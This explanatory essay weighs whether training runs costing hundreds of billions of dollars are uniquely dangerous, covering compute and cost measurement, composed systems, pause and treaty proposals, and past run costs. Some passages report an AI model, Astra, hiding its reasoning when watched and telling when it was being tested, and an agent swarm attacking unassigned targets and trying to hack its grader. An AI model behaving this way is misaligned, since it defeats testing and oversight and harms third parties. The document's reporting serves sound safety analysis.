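# Are AI training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars uniquely dangerous? The argument, the costs and the alternative of combining existing models

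## What a training run is, and what the claim says

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. A large group of computer chips works through data, usually for weeks or months, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The largest runs have grown steadily more expensive. Some people argue that a single large enough run would be uniquely dangerous, and they often put its cost at hundreds of billions of dollars.

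The size of training runs already matters in AI law and policy proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act is much less restrictive. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Whether size deserves this attention depends partly on what people mean by a run and its cost, and they use both terms loosely.

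### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody programs the model's skills by hand. The final weights make up the finished model, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it like any other file.

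The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on chosen examples, such as radiological images. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or solutions to maths or coding problems that a program can check.

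Pre-training has traditionally taken most of the computing, but a model's ability doesn't depend on pre-training alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements before January 2025 came largely from bigger models and more data, while those since then have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used.

Strictly, a training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights on a cluster of chips. Developers carry out many runs, most of them small and experimental. The final training run produces the released model and includes post-training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) draw the boundary a little differently, because a regulator has to know when a model begins to exist. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its "large pre-training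 run", which comes after any small experiments, and include everything the same company later does to that model.

Once the model exists, the company runs it to get answers or actions. This is inference. The weights normally stay fixed, and each answer uses a tiny amount of computing compared with training, though so-called reasoning models use more because they write out intermediate steps first. Since copying the weights costs almost nothing, the number of copies at work depends on how many chips are free to run them. The cluster that trained the model is an obvious place to find those chips. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes of a future powerful model whose training resources could run millions of instances of it. (Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

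### Measuring the size of a run

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation, for instance multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The European Commission gives a formula for estimating the total from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company runs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. At 40 per cent, the run uses about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is over thirty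 times the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. It is somewhat below Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest known run on its list. Developers disclose little about their recent models, so larger runs may well have gone unrecorded.

When the hardware is secret, analysts can often estimate the total computation from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens (fragments of words). Training a small model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

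Either way, the total depends on what is counted. The European Commission counts the computing a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It doesn't count exploratory research or the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model imitates. Two models of similar ability can therefore have very different official computing totals.

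Analysts measure computing work in FLOP and the capacity to do it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This calculation uses the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

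### Four sums called "the cost of training"

The smallest of these sums is the amortised cost of the final training run, which is the share of the hardware's price that the run uses up, plus energy. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates the hardware share from how fast chips lose value as better ones appear. On the paper's assumptions, a chip is worth about 72 per cent of its price after a year, and the run is charged only for the value lost while it lasts. A simpler method, multiplying the hours of chip use by a cloud company's rental price, gives figures about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think this overstates the cost for developers that own their chips or rent on private terms. Neither method includes salaries.

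R&D compute is a wider category that covers all the computing a company uses to develop models, usually over a year, including experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of all the models it released.

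The cluster also has a capital cost, which is the price of buying the chips and building the housing, power supply and cooling they need. Epoch AI estimates this cost at $35 billion for one very large site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing capacity equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips.

Industry capital expenditure is the total of such outlays across many sites and companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). This total most easily reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is the furthest from the price of a run because it also pays for a lot of inference and ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to frontier developers.

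The imaginary run above shows how far the sums can diverge. A hundred thousand chips working for 100 days make 240 million chip-hours. The going rental rate for an H100 is about $2 an hour, the midrange figure that Epoch AI uses in its own reconstructions, and at that rate the run costs $480 million. But no company can carry it out with $480 million and nothing else, because somebody must first build the cluster. New Carlisle works out at $50,000 per H100-equivalent, buildings included, and at that price 100,000 of them cost $5 billion. (This is rough, since newer chips deliver more computing per dollar than the H100 did.)

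After the 100-day run, the owner can still use the cluster for another run, for experiments or for serving customers. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster would need to stay busy for nearly three years to bring in what it cost. Reports that the run cost half a billion dollars and that it took a $5 billion machine can therefore both be true. If the developer divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, it would also spend nearly $5 billion on R&D compute that year. This sum is close to the cluster's price only by coincidence. The two are easy to confuse, and adding them would count some of the same chips twice. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They pay for the cloud company's capital cost through rent, spread over years.

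### Composed systems

Large training runs are one way to get a more capable system. Another is to combine existing models. A composed system gains new abilities from tools, other models or many copies of one model, with little or no new training.

Giving a model tools is the most common case. Suppose someone asks a model to add up a year of household spending from a folder of bank statements. On its own, the model can't open the folder and may make mistakes in long sums. With a program that opens files and another that does arithmetic, the same model can finish the job without any change to its weights. The software that connects a model to its tools is called scaffolding. Many familiar products work this way. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software.

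Copies of a model can also divide a task. If a hospital wants a summary of 400 medical papers, one copy can split the list into forty batches, forty more can each summarise ten papers, and another can merge the results and send doubtful passages back for checking. All of them run on the same weights. Together they may do better than a single copy, or they may all make the same mistake. The cost of inference rises with the number of copies and the length of the work.

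The boundary is not sharp. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. This spreads existing ability cheaply, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, but it changes the student's weights, so it is a small training run. Some developers also merge the weights of several models into one. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the compute for a frontier run is still enormous, so this threshold is far too high to define "little" new training.

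A composed system still depends on training, because its parts came from earlier runs, some of them large. It avoids a further, bigger run to reach the next level of ability. The relevant comparison is therefore between doing that bigger run and combining the models that exist today.

### Three claims in one

To say that training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars are uniquely dangerous is to claim that such runs exist, that they are dangerous, and that they are more dangerous than the alternatives. Whether one of these claims is true doesn't settle whether the others are.

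The existence claim is that such runs have taken place or are on the way. Whether it is true depends mostly on which of the four sums is meant. If $300 billion is the cost of chip time, then at the prices in the example the run would occupy more than 60 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. If it is the capital cost of the cluster, the run would need about 6 million, and the chip time would cost about $29 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet had the capacity of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Prices will change, so these numbers only indicate scale, but the two readings differ by a factor of ten and call for different evidence. Evidence about what exists now includes reconstructed costs of past runs, company accounts and the capacity of individual sites, while evidence about what is coming consists of forecasts of chip supply, electricity and finance.

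A training run's cost does not by itself make it dangerous. An expensive run could produce a mediocre model if it is badly planned, and a cheap one could produce a model that helps people build weapons. The claim depends on two links, one between the size of a run and what the resulting model can do, and another between those capabilities and harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Evidence on the first link comes from tests of models trained at different scales, especially tests for hazardous skills and behaviour such as deception. Evidence on the second comes from records of real incidents and assessments of how well safeguards hold. The AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in for capability, though the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy".

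"Uniquely" makes the claim comparative. Evidence that larger runs produce more dangerous models would not be enough to support it, because a system composed of existing models might be just as dangerous at the same level of ability. "Uniquely" could mean that only a giant run can reach some dangerous level of ability, in which case the relevant evidence is what composed systems have achieved and at what cost. It could also mean that other routes reach the same level with less risk. Testing this second claim requires comparing how often the two kinds of system fail at equal ability, whether the parts of a composed system fail together, and how easily people can notice and stop a failure. Comparing them at equal cost would not isolate the effect of design, because the systems might also differ in ability.

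## The argument that one large run concentrates risk

Opponents of giant training runs argue that these runs concentrate risk. A model's abilities may rise sharply in a single step, before anyone can test them. Every copy of the finished model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Only a few companies or states can pay for such a run, and those that do are then under pressure to use the model. These premises are separate, and few opponents rely on all of them.

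The demand to stop large runs reached a wide public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large runs. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little.

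In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with "anything remotely like current techniques". Two months later MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the book's conclusion and works out what a worldwide halt would require.

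Developers joined in during 2026, on partly different grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, but that this did not mean halting training. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

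### A leap with no second try

Developers can decide how much computation to spend on a run, but they can't know beforehand exactly what the resulting model will be able to do. The pause letter raised this concern when it described a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, and would limit computation only because nobody can confidently predict a model's skills before training it.

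The premise assumes that the results of a large run are unpredictable and that one big enough run can take a model from harmless to dangerous. If each run added only a little ability, developers could test after every one and stop when the results looked bad, even if they couldn't predict those results. Only tests of models of different sizes can show whether ability jumps suddenly.

People usually make a new technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky argues that a failure on the first try with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. He doesn't think making it safe is impossible in principle, but Futurism quotes him as writing that survival would take "precision and preparation and new scientific insights". Practice on weaker systems may not be enough, because Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not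 recover from a failure.

This version of the premise works even if ability grows slowly, because some system will still be the first that could overpower people, and its developers will never have practised on one like it. But this reasoning doesn't apply only to large runs. The first such system might come from a giant run, a cheaper run with a better method, or many copies of a smaller model working together.

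Developers can shorten the leap between tested models by testing during the run. Training software regularly saves the model's weights, and testers can run these checkpoints like any other model. Suppose a new run will use sixteen times as much computation as the last one. Testing each time the total doubles would limit each untested stretch to one doubling, whereas testing only at the end would leave the whole sixteenfold increase untested until then. Under Scher and colleagues' own draft, inspectors could ask for checkpoints from the medium-sized runs it permits and order a pause if they saw worrying skills or behaviour.

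Tests on a checkpoint from pre-training may understate what the model can do after post-training. A recent case also raises doubts about whether test results can be trusted. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. So a developer can interrupt a run. But Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Test points seem to work better for skills that a model displays openly, such as Astra's hacking, than for tendencies that it might hide.

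Amodei instead sees the leap in the automation of AI research. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help to build their successors. The end point of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and develops the next one by itself. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the new code in the company's codebase, though people still chose most of the goals. A month later 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

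On this view, the danger is the shrinking interval between models. A quick series of moderate runs could be as worrying as one giant run, and limiting the size of each run would do little to reduce the danger. Anthropic has adopted a delay instead. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes the underlying fear that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, faster research is still a reason to test more often, but not to expect a sudden loss of control.

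### The same flaw in every copy

Because all copies of a model share its weights, one flaw in the weights can make every copy fail at once.

Compare two ways of running 100 AI systems. In one, all 100 are copies of a single model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its weights contain a flaw that makes every copy fail. In the other, 100 separate models each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, and no failure makes another more likely. The expected number of failures is the same:

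100 copies: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

100 independent systems: 100 × 0.01 = 1

The chance that all of them fail together is not:

100 copies: 0.01, or one in a hundred

100 independent systems: 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is zero for any practical purpose

Even the chance that ten or more of the independent systems fail is below one in ten million.

The copies are less likely to produce any failure. The chance that at least one system fails is 1 per cent for the copies and about 63 per cent for the independent systems (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A bank that wants no errors would therefore do better with the copies, while a country that needs most of its power stations to keep running would do better with independent systems. The premise depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If 100 simultaneous failures are exactly 100 times as bad as one, the expected harm is the same for both arrangements.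 If they are far worse than that, because nothing is left to take over or because the failing systems act together, copies of one model are more dangerous.

Real systems fall between these cases. Copies of a model receive different inputs, so a flaw triggered only by a rare request will usually show up in one copy at a time, unless an attacker sends the same request to all of them. Models from separate runs can also share flaws, because their developers often use similar data and methods.

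Amodei's main example of a group failure is an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that take actions by themselves through software tools) on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

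The incident shows that correlated failure can happen in practice. It is weaker evidence that shared weights are the cause, because the agents were also collaborating. Identical models might all have gone wrong in the same way, or one agent could have misled others. A mixture of models would have helped in the first case, but the remedy in the second would be to restrict what agents can pass to one another, whatever models they run on.

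A developer can limit the damage from a shared flaw by releasing a model in stages. The Business Times reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026 after finding that it posed unusual cybersecurity risks. At first, only members of a consortium called Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic writes that the model found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software in the project's first weeks, which gave defenders a chance to fix them before similar tools spread. Shared weights also make some corrections easier, because the developer can replace every copy it controls with one repaired version.

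Staged release works only while the owner has sole control of the weights. A thief who copies them gets the full model without paying for the training run, and the owner can't correct the stolen copy later. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its weights better.

Releasing a model's weights openly has the same effect as theft, except that the owner chooses it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train as of mid-2025. The weights of many are already public, and Scher and colleagues concede that no treaty could stop people from using them. They aim only to prevent large improvements, by capping further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

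### Few owners, and few sites to watch

Very few people decide whether to start a training run that costs billions of dollars. The pause letter says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world.

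Amodei shares some of this concern, although he runs one of the companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments because they have large data centres and expertise and may influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that frontier companies will need access to capital because training has a "really big upfront cost", according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*.

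Yudkowsky doesn't rely on this premise. He calls superhuman AI a technology that "can have no true owner", because he expects it to kill everyone, including the people who built it. A single system can't both stay under its owners' control and escape it. Someone unsure which will happen can reasonably worry about both, but the two fears call for different remedies. More competition might spread power more widely but also give more developers a chance to lose control of their systems.

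A run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would also have a safety advantage, because it would be among the easiest to notice. Scher and colleagues note that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. They think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

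Anthropic seems to contradict this when it writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", but the two claims are mostly about different things. A satellite can show a building and the heat coming off it, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access to the chips, at least until chipmakers develop reliable monitoring devices. They cite an estimate that good ones will take two to five years to develop.

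Watching a few sites makes it easier to stop a run, but it doesn't spread power more widely and may move it from company executives to whoever controls the inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each hold a veto over the treaty's technical body. China's reaction to Amodei's proposal, which also includes tighter limits on chip exports to China, suggests how hard agreement would be. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

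### Pressure to use what the money bought

The last premise is that spending a huge sum on a model pushes its developer to release it, even when the safety evidence is poor. Buntz comes closest to stating this directly. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a possible pause, soon after it had raised $65 billion and as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Buntz points out that public investors would want the company to turn costly computing into revenue every quarter.

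Most of the texts put more weight on rivalry than on the sum spent. The pause letter describes an "out-of-control race", and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. 80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds a model back, a rival can win customers, investors and researchers with a better one. OpenAI's safety framework has said since 2025 that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the situation to Boeing's with the 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the plane's limitations, and people died as a result.

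Strictly speaking, money already spent is no reason to release a model, because the owner can't get it back either way. The relevant sums are future sales, chip rent and loan repayments. The cost of training a model is also separate from the cost of the cluster. In the example of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, the chip time cost $480 million and the cluster $5 billion. An owner that shelves the finished model loses the benefit of the $480 million and any sales the model would have brought in, but keeps the cluster. Hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres therefore create strong pressure to keep chips busy, but much weaker pressure to release any one model.

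The evidence from companies' actions in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI released Astra despite the testers' doubts. Yet Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing because of safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei said the company probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result.

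Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's later delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the new run or can check when it starts, and the products on sale that autumn arrived on schedule. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence of what investors think of delays, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

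Amodei proposes to address the verification problem by having independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like that of employees, and check the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic has committed to this, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same. The companies' willingness to stop is more conditional. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, and argues that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who leads. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei also called for mandatory testing of advanced models. A legal requirement would ease the rivalry, since no company would fall behind by obeying it. But President Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins".

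### The price of MIRI's line

MIRI's draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Both limits are far below the compute that hundreds of billions of dollars would buy. This suggests that MIRI, which is among those most worried about large runs, doesn't think the danger is limited to runs that expensive.

The assumptions of the earlier example also give the price of the cap. For H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the number of chip-hours is

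10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 702,000

At $2 an hour, this comes to about $1.4 million. In one of their calculations, Scher and colleagues more optimistically assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent of peak speed. Those assumptions lower the price to about $560,000. Both figures cover chip time only.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the cap in about seven hours. If all the money went on chip time, the $300 billion run from the earlier example would use about 200,000 times as much compute as the cap allows. Monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, which costs about $14,000.

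Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They therefore set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with current methods, to leave room for methods to improve. They do not claim that every run above $1.4 million is dangerous. In August 2025 the cap was already slightly below the computation used to train some models near the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, used about three times as much computation as the cap allows.

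The most restrictive version of the argument rests on uncertainty about where the danger begins and on the belief that a mistake could be irreversible. It would ban a run costing $2 million as well as one costing hundreds of billions. Someone who thinks that only the larger run is dangerous needs evidence of a threshold between those two sums.

The low cap also weakens the answer that large runs are easy to watch. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a thousand would cost roughly $31 million. Many companies could afford that, and the researchers aren't sure intelligence services could find a cluster of this size. Their draft would therefore require every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a registered and monitored facility. Giant runs are easier to watch because they need a few conspicuous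 sites, but this helps much less with everything else the researchers want to prevent.

### What builds up under a cap

A cap on computation becomes less effective as people find ways to do more with the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without permission. Progress can also come in bursts. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

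In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed lowering the ceiling over time to compensate. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself, though they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Supervising what scientists may study is still far more intrusive than counting chips.

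Unused hardware can build up as well. Suppose governments hold a cap in place for three years while the stock of chips doubles every year and research continues at its usual pace. When the cap ends, developers have eight times as many chips and methods 27 times as efficient, which together allow a run with 216 times the effective computation possible before. The first run after the cap could then be the kind of untested leap the cap was meant to prevent.

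The strength of this objection depends on how long the cap lasts and how it ends. Six months of progress at the same rate would have made methods only about 1.7 times as efficient, so the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause carried little risk of a build-up, but it also offered little time for safety work. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. MIRI's draft would keep the cap until researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in making AI pursue its developers' intended goals. One suggested condition for lifting the cap is a single, globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. A gradual exit like this could avoid the leap. The greater danger is that a government breaks the agreement while the chips still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might move quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a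 decade or more if the world had dismantled its chips and factories. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing models.

Amodei also objects that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He considers current models a "gold mine" for that work. Stopping today would keep those models available for study, so his objection has less force against MIRI's draft than it had against the pause letter.

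Amodei's own plan is to keep training, but more slowly. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. Developers would keep using new chips and methods as they arrived, so far fewer would build up unused. But if Yudkowsky is right that there is only one try at the first superhuman system, a slower pace only postpones that try. The value of the plan depends on what researchers can learn in the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

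## What single training runs have cost

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run of any model whose training cost outsiders have estimated. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $490 million. A $300 billion run would cost about 600 times as much. Developers seldom publish what they spend on a single run, so nearly all such figures are outside estimates, and some could be several times too high or too low.

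### From chips or arithmetic to dollars

The simplest reconstruction needs three numbers:

cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Analysts who know nothing about the cluster but can estimate the computation work backwards from FLOP instead. Denain and Wu use this version:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Take Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fairly precise estimate because it rests on the model's size and the amount of training data. At a utilisation of 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed, the run needs

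3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 26.7 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, this costs about $53 million. At 30 per cent utilisation, the cost rises to $71 million, and at 50 per cent it falls to $43 million.

Utilisation also depends on the kind of training. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume less than 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. If Meta's chips had averaged 10 per cent, the same computation would have cost more than $210 million. The total number of FLOPs therefore becomes a less accurate guide to cost as post-training grows.

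When a company discloses neither its hardware nor its data, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It takes models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve relating compute to score on each test, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI therefore grades the entries in its database, expecting a "confident" entry to lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

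Executives' remarks occasionally provide a check on cost estimates. Test scores suggest that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $51 million on the assumptions used for Llama. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

### What GPT-4 cost

The best study of the earlier record, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), estimated the cost of 45 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The cost of the final run, counting hardware depreciation and energy, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. A revised version of the full paper fits the trend to 41 models and finds the same rate, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

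For the hardware part, Cottier and colleagues turned the loss of value during the run into a formula that covers chips, servers and network:

hardware cost ≈ value at the start × length in years × 0.32

The factor of 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value, so a 100-day run uses up just under 9 per cent of the hardware's starting value. On average, the AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, the network 17 per cent and energy about 9 per cent.

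Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the total, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The staff share is the least certain, because they estimated it by counting the people credited on each model's paper and guessing how much of their time had gone into the model. Google credited 941 people with Gemini and OpenAI credited 284 with GPT-4, but the difference may reflect how each company gives credit as much as how much work was done.

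The team put the final run of GPT-4 at $40 million, the most of any model announced by then. A rival method counts the full price of the hardware that the run needs, plus salaries, energy and other running costs while the company creates the model. It puts the cost of GPT-4 at about half a billion dollars. Its supporters point out that developers usually get low rental rates only by committing to the chips for years, long after the run is over. Their total for GPT-4 fits reports that OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained the model.

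| What the sum covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Rent for the chips during the final run, at long-contract rates | about $60 million |
| Hardware value used up over the whole development | $90 million |
| Investment needed to create the model | about $500 million |
| Purchase price of the training hardware | $800 million |

The $40 million, $90 million and $800 million figures are from Cottier and colleagues. The investment total is lower than their figure for buying the hardware alone because it is based on different evidence about what the chips cost.

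The investment method is better for judging who can compete, since a newcomer with $40 million could not have built GPT-4. But it overstates how much went into the model, because OpenAI could reuse the chips for the next one. At GPT-4's ratio of 20 to 1, a company that bought $300 billion of hardware for a run would use up about $15 billion in hardware value and energy.

Even estimates of the final run alone can differ greatly depending on the method. Cottier and colleagues put Gemini Ultra at $30 million, while the Stanford AI Index of 2025 put it at around $192 million, according to IBTimes Singapore's *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets*. Google trains on its own TPUs, which it rents out but doesn't sell, so anyone pricing a TPU has to either guess what it costs to make or use the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues' two figures were about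 $2,200 and $12,100, and they used a value in between. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises their estimate of cost growth from 2.4 to about 3 times a year.

### The record in late 2026

If the cost of the most expensive run had kept growing 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, it would have reached about $310 million by July 2025. Grok 4 was well above that. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 246 million H100-hours, almost exactly the size of the imaginary run of 100,000 chips for 100 days. It based the estimate on what it knew of the resources behind Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. Renting that much chip time at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives $490 million.

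Epoch AI also estimated the run's cost from the hardware's loss of value and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and again got $490 million. Both estimates rely on the same 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't show that the hours are right. If Epoch AI got the hours wrong because xAI's public statements are often vague, both estimates are wrong.

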